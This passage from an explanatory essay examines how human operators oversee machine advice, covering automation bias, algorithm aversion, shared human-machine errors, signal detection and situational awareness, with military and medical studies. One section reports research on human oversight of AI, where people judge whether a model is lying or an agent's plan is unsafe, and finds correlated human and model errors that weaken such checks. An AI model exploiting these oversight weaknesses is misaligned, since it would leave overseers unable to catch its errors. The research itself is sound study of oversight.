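An opponent can raise *a* without making the operator trust the machine more. If *w* stays at 0.63 but the opponent picks cases that the operator alone would misjudge 73% of the time, *a* rises to 0.90, as in the third row of the table. A crew that can identify drones by eye in daylight but not at night should expect the decoys at night. Like the machine's record, the operator's 20% error rate is an average over easy and hard cases, and both are unreliable once an opponent chooses the cases.

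Some researchers leave out the first term, the mistakes that the person and the machine share. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases in which the two disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell whose recommendation the person followed. That is sensible for measuring trust, but predictions of wrong decisions have to include the shared mistakes, which can be most of the total.

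### Shared mistakes

Operators are usually less accurate on the cases the machine gets wrong than on other cases, partly because a blurred image or an ambiguous message is hard for both. This means that operators' errors are usually not independent of the machine's.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human judgments on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Unassisted groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right only 36.7% of the time.

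Assistance made this overlap worse. When people saw three candidate answers from the model, in random order and with a short rationale for each, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell to 20.6%. On the questions it had got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, barely different from before, so the large loss of useful corrections doesn't show in the total. The comparison was observational, and the researchers chose tasks because models did badly on them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a machine with a 5% error rate.

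The effect of a model's help may depend on how it is presented. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's top two answers helped when the model was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question (subtasks), without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern. When Shi and colleagues tried a version of the subtask method, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions the assisting model had got wrong. This is probably because their version usually filled in the model's answers beforehand, as it did for 96% of the subtasks on one dataset.

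A second person is also a weaker check than one might expect. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes, and simulated having a second person, who had not seen the machine's answer, break the tie whenever the first disagreed with the machine. When the machine was wrong and the first person was right, the second sided with the machine 53% of the time. A second machine may be an even weaker check. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, but 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

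Shared evidence can do harm even when the operator reasons about it carefully. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person and a machine that each hold evidence, some of it shared. A person who treats the machine's conclusion as independent counts the shared evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

Counting the same evidence twice can reverse a decision, as an invented example shows. An operator has ten equally strong reports about a vehicle. Six correctly suggest that it is civilian, and four, all planted by an opponent, suggest that it is military. On this evidence the operator would correctly hold fire. The machine has seen five of the same reports, including all four fakes, and so recommends an attack. If the operator adds the machine's tally to their own, the count becomes seven for civilian and eight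 for military, and they attack, even though the machine has supplied no new information. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault, here a single false source, misleads several supposedly separate checks.

In this example, an operator who gave the machine's tally less than two-thirds of its full weight would have decided correctly. Kong and colleagues conclude more generally that some distrust can protect a person who doesn't notice the overlap, and that a more capable machine can make such a person less accurate. But they have little evidence of double-counting in practice. They tested their model on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 language models, and the overlap in that data was too small to show how well people allowed for it. The data did show that people underused the machine's information, giving it only about a quarter of the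 weight it deserved, although assistance still raised their accuracy by 21 points.

There is better evidence that people find agreement persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs and written specifications. Some participants could see what the system had concluded from each. When the two conclusions matched, these participants followed the system's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference. The experimenters had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions matched. Outside the laboratory, agreement is often a sign that advice is right, so it is reasonable to trust it more, unless an opponent can tamper with both sources.

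### Sensitivity, thresholds and rare events

The error formula counts all mistakes equally, but firing at a friendly aircraft and missing a missile have different consequences. Signal detection theory, which researchers applied early on to wartime radar operators, distinguishes these errors. It assumes that the evidence for a threat varies in strength and that threats and harmless objects sometimes look similar. It separates an observer's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell threats from harmless objects, from their threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they report a threat. Lowering the threshold catches more threats and produces more false alarms, but does not change sensitivity.

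Signal detection theory can describe a person, a machine or the two together on one scale (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*). Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where a person and an automatic monitor watch the same process, and the monitor alerts the person. Such a system has two thresholds, one in the machine and one in the operator, and a sensible setting for each depends on the other. For example, a machine that raises an alarm at the slightest sign works well only if the operator has time to check every alarm.

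Rare events make this much harder. Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile and that a detector correctly labels 99% of hostile tracks and 99% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks:

- 100 are hostile, and the detector raises an alarm for 99 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector raises an alarm for 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so 91% of alarms are false even though the detector's overall error rate is 1%. For an operator who sees only the alarms, m is therefore 0.91, and the overall 1% rate is no use for deciding whether to believe the next alarm.

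Under the theory's usual assumptions (bell-shaped distributions with the same spread), raising the detector's threshold could cut its false alarms from 999 to about 100, but it would catch 94 of the hostile tracks instead of 99. About half of its alarms would then be real. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the five additional missed tracks would do. With the original threshold and no other evidence, firing at every alarm makes sense only if missing a hostile track is at least ten times as bad as hitting a harmless one.

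The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common threats are, which an opponent partly controls. If a massed attack raises the share of hostile tracks from one in 1,000 to one in ten, about 92% of the same detector's alarms will be real. An operator who has learned over quiet months that nearly every alarm is false would then act far too slowly. Flying many decoys lowers the share of alarms that are real. Operators would need to shift their own thresholds a long way to keep up with these changes. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarises earlier research suggesting that people shift their thresholds in the direction of an automated aid's diagnosis, but by less than they should.

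The theory can also describe how people handle advice, if the operator's task is to detect whether the advice is right. Sensitivity is then the operator's ability to tell good advice from bad, and the threshold is their general willingness to accept advice. Telling operators to trust the machine less moves only the threshold. It lowers a but raises b, which helps during an attack but does harm afterwards. Better sensitivity would lower both rates, but it requires evidence about the individual case. Berger and colleagues found that sensitivity did not consistently improve when the machine explained its advice.

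### Teams compared with people and machines alone

Experiments can measure the error rates of the person, the machine and the team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* To average results from studies with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

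Teams did better than people alone (g = +0.64), but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the result applies quite directly to machine advisers. The invented team shows the same pattern in normal conditions, with 54 mistakes compared with 200 for the operator alone and 50 for the machine alone.

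The average combines two very different results. When the machine was better alone, the team did worse than the machine (g = −0.54). When the person was better alone, the team did better than either (g = +0.46). One of the experiments found both patterns using the same interface and a machine that was 73% accurate in each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and the team 69%, less than the machine. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. The machine mislabeled 27% of the birds and the team only 10%, so participants followed at most 37% of the machine's wrong labels. In the hotel task, participants must have overruled the machine more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

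Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. This does not show that a team will cope well when deception has made the machine weaker than the operator, because the machines in these experiments were weaker for ordinary reasons and nobody had picked the cases to exploit the participants' blind spots.

The type of task also mattered. Choosing between fixed options, which is what most operators do, was associated with losses (g = −0.27), while creating something, such as a text or an image, was associated with gains (g = +0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain by itself was not, since it rested on only 34 of the 370 comparisons.

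All of this evidence predates today's models, but the same three researchers have now repeated their review for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and had included 420 papers by 26 October 2026. As before, teams did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or machine did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). The second result rests on a small part of the data, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the machine working alone. The human checks on the AI agents' work were also small. Teams did better where people and machines handled different parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments because the studies differed in many other ways.

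*From Tool to Teammate*, a recent randomised trial with 70 clinicians, found the same pattern in medicine. Clinicians who worked with an AI system reached 85% accuracy in diagnosis when the machine went first and 82% when the clinician did. Clinicians with ordinary resources reached 75%, and the machine alone reached 90%. The gap between the teams and the machine was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians made the machine's answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them either. Combining answers mathematically has worked better in at least one study. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models, and the mixed groups were more accurate than either physicians or models alone.

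## When operators accept wrong advice and when they reject right advice

How often an operator accepts wrong advice (a in the error formula) or rejects right advice (b) depends largely on how closely they check the machine. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, at first with cockpits in mind. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students track a target and watch a set of gauges in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

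Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events that the gauges showed but the computer did not flag, while students without it responded to 97% of them. Students also followed about 65% of the computer's recommendations that the gauges contradicted. The correct information was on the screen throughout, so these are much clearer cases of automation bias than the Tornado shootdown.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the same researchers, traced omission errors to lapses of attention. It traced commission errors partly to students overlooking the gauges and partly to their belief that the computer's judgment was better than their own.

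In these experiments and those below, the machine's errors were either random or inserted by the experimenters. Nobody chose errors to exploit a particular person's blind spots, so the results describe how people handle ordinary faults.

### How over-reliance builds up

An operator who is new to a machine has good reason to check its advice. But checking takes effort, and as long as the advice is right, that effort brings no visible benefit, so the operator gradually checks less.

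In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993), volunteers did three flight tasks at once, one of which, monitoring the engine, was automated. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets.

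It can be quite rational to stop checking, as an invented example shows. Suppose it takes an operator one minute to check a recommendation, and acting on a wrong one costs 200 minutes of repair work. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one recommendation in 200 is wrong. An operator who starts with no idea of the error rate and sees n correct recommendations in a row might estimate it as:

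estimated error rate = 1 / (n + 2)

Under a standard rule for learning from an unbroken run, an operator who has seen 198 correct recommendations estimates that the next has a one in 200 chance of being wrong, and stops checking. Then a sensor wears out, and one recommendation in 20 is wrong. Each minute of checking would now save ten minutes on average, but the operator may not find this out for a long time, because without checks the machine's record still looks perfect.

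Divided attention makes this worse. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's volunteers had only the engine to watch, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Laziness and blind trust therefore don't fully explain why volunteers neglected the engine in the first experiment. They had three tasks to do and focused on the two that weren't automated. An air-defence officer with a radio call to answer and several tracks to watch has the same reason to leave classification to the computer.

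Time pressure also reduces checking, although it makes good advice more valuable. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Wharton School, 2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People who used it also became more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer with little thought of one's own.

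The second experiment added a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Correct advice restored some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, while wrong advice still reduced accuracy. Operators who must decide quickly therefore have a real reason to rely on the machine, and it will help them most of the time. But right advice helps them most when they have the least time to spot wrong advice. The three experiments involved more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 answers, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results. However, the participants were solving puzzles, and people may defer to a machine more readily on a puzzle than on a decision to fire.

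Finally, a machine can make an operator feel less responsible for the outcome. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, calls this moral buffering. If the result is disastrous, an operator who followed the machine can share the blame with it and with the commanders who approved it, rather than having to live with the result of their own judgment. This may lead the operator to put protecting their conscience ahead of making the best decision.

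In an experiment on accountability, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. Adding a colleague may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), they and Bonnie Rosenblatt found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the computer had not flagged and to follow wrong recommendations. Perhaps each member expected the other to check, but the crews could also have made these errors because both members trusted the computer equally.

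### The curve of AI knowledge

If over-reliance comes partly from overestimating machines, people who understand machines better should be less prone to it. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

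People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the comparison holds, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to over-rely on it.

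The upper end of the curve is hard to interpret because Horowitz and Kahn's measure combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and experience, such as having used a translation app or written computer code. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Most of those at the top had therefore used AI or read a lot about it, and the experiment provides very little evidence about people with expert knowledge.

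### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants first learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. In each of the ten real rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the first five rounds, which were easier, the visible features were enough to identify it. In some of the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

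After their first answer, participants usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants then confirmed or changed their answer. The main results were:

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
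| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice (comparison of conditions) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues give two sets of switching figures without reconciling them. The figures in one set are about half those in the other, but in both sets cadets switched roughly 40% less often than civilians.

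The figures for wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. About half of the advice was wrong, so doubling these figures gives roughly the 8.3% and 18.2% in the next row. The second pair is more useful for judging over-reliance because it seems to cover only the rounds in which the advice was wrong.

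Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), but whether it was human or AI made little difference to them. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both levels of testing (11.7% and 11.4%). This difference between the groups is probably the best evidence that the cadets had a sounder approach to advice, although the extensively tested adviser was just as likely to be wrong as the one still in testing.

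Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians'. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did have more AI background and were warier of AI. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. A civilian who couldn't tell the aircraft apart had little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's, so changing it may have been sensible, even if a more skilled person could have interpreted the evidence.

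The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a large difference between the groups. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone guessing at random would get at least four out of five right nearly one time in five. Adjusting for this score therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest can be mistaken for an effect of attending West Point.

Skill also affected how many chances people had to be misled. With two options, wrong advice can change a person's answer only if their first answer was right. If practice accuracy carried over to the real rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it (8.3 / 0.77), and civilians about 35% of the time (18.2 / 0.52). These rough estimates suggest that the true difference in resistance to wrong advice was larger than the published one. They don't show whether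 the difference came from knowing about AI or about aircraft.

The study's own analysis gives little support to the idea that education about AI protected the cadets. Once the researchers controlled for group, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. They tested for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the larger experiment. Still, if the explanation were right, one would expect some sign of it here.

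The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. By 2025 many cadets would have used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Identifying aircraft doesn't depend on that knowledge, but deciding whether to trust advice does, and testing the claim about people's understanding would require a new civilian survey. The samples differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended one American academy, 72% were men, and they received a small amount of course credit. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% were men.

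The study gives good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than these civilians did, but weak evidence about why. A better test would compare cadets and civilians in the same year, after training both groups until they could identify the aircraft equally well.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Professional skill does not always give this protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

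Doctors given error-free advice averaged 85%, and those given the faulty advice averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The faulty advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no group without AI, so it compared doctors who got wrong advice on some cases with doctors who got right advice on all of them. Some of the first group would have misdiagnosed those cases without any advice. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. It still casts doubt on the idea that a course on AI and a medical degree are enough to make wrong advice harmless.

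### How operators come to reject right advice

Kahn and colleagues give the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Some of the crew also misread or misreported what the system showed, believing that the aircraft was descending towards them when the ship's data showed it climbing, so this was not simply a case of rejecting correct advice. Still, the machine's information was better than the crew's judgment, and using it would have saved the airliner.

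People often lose faith in a machine after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They were more forgiving of the human's mistakes.

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes an investment game in which trust built up and then collapsed. Players received advice over several game days from either an algorithm or a human expert. By the seventh day, they followed the algorithm about 16 percentage points more often than the human. After the advice failed badly, they followed the algorithm 54% of the time and the human 56%, roughly where both had started. The rate for the algorithm had therefore fallen about 18 points more than the rate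 for the human. By the tenth day, the rates had recovered to 65% for the algorithm and 58% for the human, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Operators can therefore go from accepting too much advice to rejecting too much within days, even if the machine's accuracy has hardly changed. They are likely to accept too much after the machine has performed well for a long time, and to reject too much just after a conspicuous failure. The players in the investment game were online volunteers, who may be unusually comfortable with technology, so other people might have been slower to trust the algorithm.

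The West Point study's figures are doubtful evidence of aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected right advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But only about half of those rounds had right advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. It probably includes many participants who had already given the right answer, saw that the AI agreed, and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that not switching may reflect confidence in one's first answer. The similar totals for cadets and civilians are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse.

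### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest experiment on military users found that they were averse to AI advice, although critics of AI targeting had expected automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a close replica of a real military AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

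*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

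The result matters because much of the legal debate assumes that soldiers will approve whatever the machine recommends. But it compares approval of machine and human recommendations, which is different from the wrongful acceptance rate. Suppose that officers approve 80% of unjustified strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 70% when a machine does. They are averse to the machine compared with the analyst, but they still follow the machine's wrong advice most of the time. Lower approval for the machine also isn't necessarily a mistake, because some extra caution is justified if the machine is less reliable than the analyst or the officer can't tell how reliable it is.

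The researchers describe the more detailed explanations as encouraging more thoughtful evaluation, but a rise in approvals can't establish this by itself. A persuasive explanation could lead officers to approve more unsound recommendations as well as more sound ones, and it would be an improvement if only approvals of sound ones rose. Transparency also doesn't always reduce aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its predictions. Showing them how the model worked had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant among the 280 participants.

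Accounts of the war in Gaza seem to conflict with the Israeli experiment. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites investigative reports that people checked AI-generated targets for less than a minute. It attributes the haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of the targeting system Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

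Both accounts could fit the experiment. A soldier who privately distrusts the machine may still approve its targets quickly if their commander expects dozens of approvals a day. An observer would see the same short check and approval as in automation bias, but the cause would be an order or a quota. Experiments that test one person at a time, without a commander or a queue of targets, mostly miss this pressure.

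### Cadets who ignored the labels

An Australian experiment found neither over-reliance on the machine nor any benefit from it. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films through a simulated remote weapon. A stranger came into view near friendly soldiers, carrying a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and these labels were sometimes wrong.

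Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves, and perhaps also discounted the labels because the instructions had warned that they might be inaccurate.

Ignoring the labels protected the cadets from wrong ones, but it may also have led them to make some wrong decisions. In one series of films, they were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger had a camera than when he had a rifle, and a correct label could have prevented some of those mistakes. However, the estimates come from 81 participants who each watched 12 films, and they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the labels in either direction.

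### What could explain the differences

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from how accurate the advice was. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study worked with a computer that was nearly always right, which encourages people to stop checking. In the West Point study, the advice was wrong about half the time, and ten rounds were too few for participants to get used to a long run of correct advice. A recommendation between two options that is right half the time carries no information, so participants who ignored it lost nothing overall. Such an experiment probably understates how much people would rely on a machine that had been right for months.

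How operators respond to advice also depends on whether they can check it and how much effort checking takes. The Australian cadets could see the stranger's hands, and the West Point participants had to give their own answer before receiving any advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the assistant first and skip most of the reasoning. Skitka and colleagues' students could check the gauges, but only by taking attention away from another task.

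The experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) varied the effort needed to check an AI's advice. Participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. They relied too much on wrong advice when checking it was hard work, and less when an explanation made the error easy to see or a correct answer earned them more money. This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. It also helps to explain why explanations have had mixed results, since an explanation saves the operator no time if verifying it takes as long as solving the original problem.

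High stakes give operators a stronger reason to check advice, but they can do so only if they have time and something to check it against. Stakes also change which mistake people fear. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act. An officer who wrongly approves a strike on a building may kill a family, while one who wrongly rejects it misses a target and may never hear of it again. This could make officers cautious about strikes in general, but it doesn't explain why they were more cautious with the machine than with human analysts, since the strike was just as deadly in both cases.

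Blame may explain that gap. A human analyst can answer questions, defend a report and be punished for carelessness. If a machine is wrong, the officer who approved the strike may be the only person left to blame. Moral buffering predicts the opposite, because in that theory the officer can shift blame to the machine. The Israeli result fits the first explanation better, at least when the alternative is advice from another person. Neither theory has been tested directly on this point. An experiment could tell some officers that they alone would answer for a mistaken strike and others that the system's developers would share responsibility.

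In air defence, fear of blame may instead push operators to accept the machine's warnings. Holding fire against a real missile can kill the operator's own comrades, so rejecting a warning is no longer the safe choice. The operator also has very little time and often sees only what the machine displays. The Israeli findings are therefore little reassurance about a Patriot crew, even though both groups are military and both decide whether to use force.

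Feedback can correct either error, but it has to be frequent and reliable. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback on each puzzle, yet wrong advice from the assistant still lowered their accuracy. Operators in the field usually get much less feedback. A targeting officer may never find out who was in the building, and feedback may come only when something has gone badly wrong. Operators would then learn about the machine mainly from its worst failures, which could turn over-reliance into aversion without making them better at recognising wrong advice.

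Expertise helps most when it lets the operator judge the case without the machine's help. That would explain why cadets who could identify the aircraft resisted wrong advice better than civilians who could not. The doctors had far more relevant training than either group, but a written case can support several plausible diagnoses, and fluent advice can make the wrong one seem well founded. Experts who can't tell from the evidence that the advice is wrong are not much more likely than beginners to reject it.

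## How operators lose track of the situation

An operator can recognise wrong advice only by knowing something that contradicts it. The Patriot crew had very little such knowledge. In other disasters, people had contrary facts available in the room, sometimes on the same console, and still lost track of them. Automation makes this more likely, because a person who relies on a machine to monitor the situation usually knows less about it.

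### Three levels of awareness

The standard theory, developed by the American engineer Mica Endsley in the 1980s and 1990s, divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. An operator might notice an aircraft's height and heading (level 1), realise that it is climbing away from an airport as an airliner would (level 2) and expect it to pass overhead in two minutes (level 3). A mistake at level 1 usually leads to mistakes at the other two, but an operator can also get every fact right and still misunderstand what is happening.

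When a machine does the watching, level 1 suffers because people look elsewhere. In cars, situational awareness depends heavily on where drivers look. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving experiments, found that drivers who used the automation to do other things were less aware than manual drivers. Drivers using the automation who were asked to watch for objects could be more aware than manual drivers, so the loss of awareness came mostly from how people used their spare attention. Studies of partly automated cars have still produced conflicting results on how much drivers look away from the road (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

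Level 2 awareness suffers when operators see the machine's output but don't understand what it means. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At a normal approach speed, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree slope descends only about 800 feet a minute, so the autopilot took the aircraft down roughly four times as steeply as they intended.

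Level 3 fails when the operator can't predict the machine. Boeing left the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, which relied on a single sensor, out of the flight manuals. In two crashes that killed 346 people, false readings from that sensor left pilots facing nose-down commands and contradictory warnings that they had no training to understand, according to a study by Shannon Beers summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*.

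The operator therefore has to keep track of the machine's condition as well as the outside world. Gettysburg's sailors did not know that their IFF was failing, so they could not know how much weight to give a missing reply.

### Measuring what an operator knows

Endsley's best-known way of measuring awareness is to freeze a simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the screens and ask the operator questions such as "Which aircraft are climbing?" or "Which will come within missile range in the next two minutes?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. This is more objective than asking people how aware they felt, since someone with a badly mistaken picture of the situation may still feel well informed.

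The method has some blind spots:

- It tests memory. A skilled operator may not remember an altitude because they know exactly where to find it.
- Questions about altitude can teach people to watch altitude for the rest of the session.
- Nobody can freeze a real air attack, so the results come from simulators.

Deception also makes awareness harder to measure, because the experimenter has to decide what counts as a right answer. Suppose the display shows ten hostile drones, but six are decoys. An operator who answers "ten" has read the display correctly but missed the decoys. A test that scores answers against the display would rate that operator's awareness as excellent.

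Many recent experiments with AI advisers don't measure awareness. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, for example, shows how advice affected the cadets' choices but not what they understood about the scene.

### Taking over from the machine

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on what happens when an operator suddenly has to manage alone. In a navigation task, some participants chose every route themselves, while others used an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. Of those who used it, some received recommendations, some could approve or veto the program's choice, and some left every choice to it, until the program failed and they had to choose routes without it.

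People who had left more to the program took longer to decide after it failed, and the delays were longer among those with lower awareness. They could still report the basic facts about as well as people working manually, but they had lost level 2 awareness, the understanding of what those facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person watching a program choose a route can read the information without working out what it implies, as they would have to if they were choosing the route themselves.

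This finding is a problem for a common defence of human oversight, that the operator has all the data on the screen. Displaying data helps operators perceive it but doesn't ensure that they reason about it.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had made a broader argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong. But automation takes away regular practice at controlling the process and seeing the results, and without that practice the operator's manual skill and feel for the process fade.

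Designers often install a machine because it does a job better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check its work. People are also bad at monitoring when almost nothing happens, and their attention declines within about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the largest investment in operator training.

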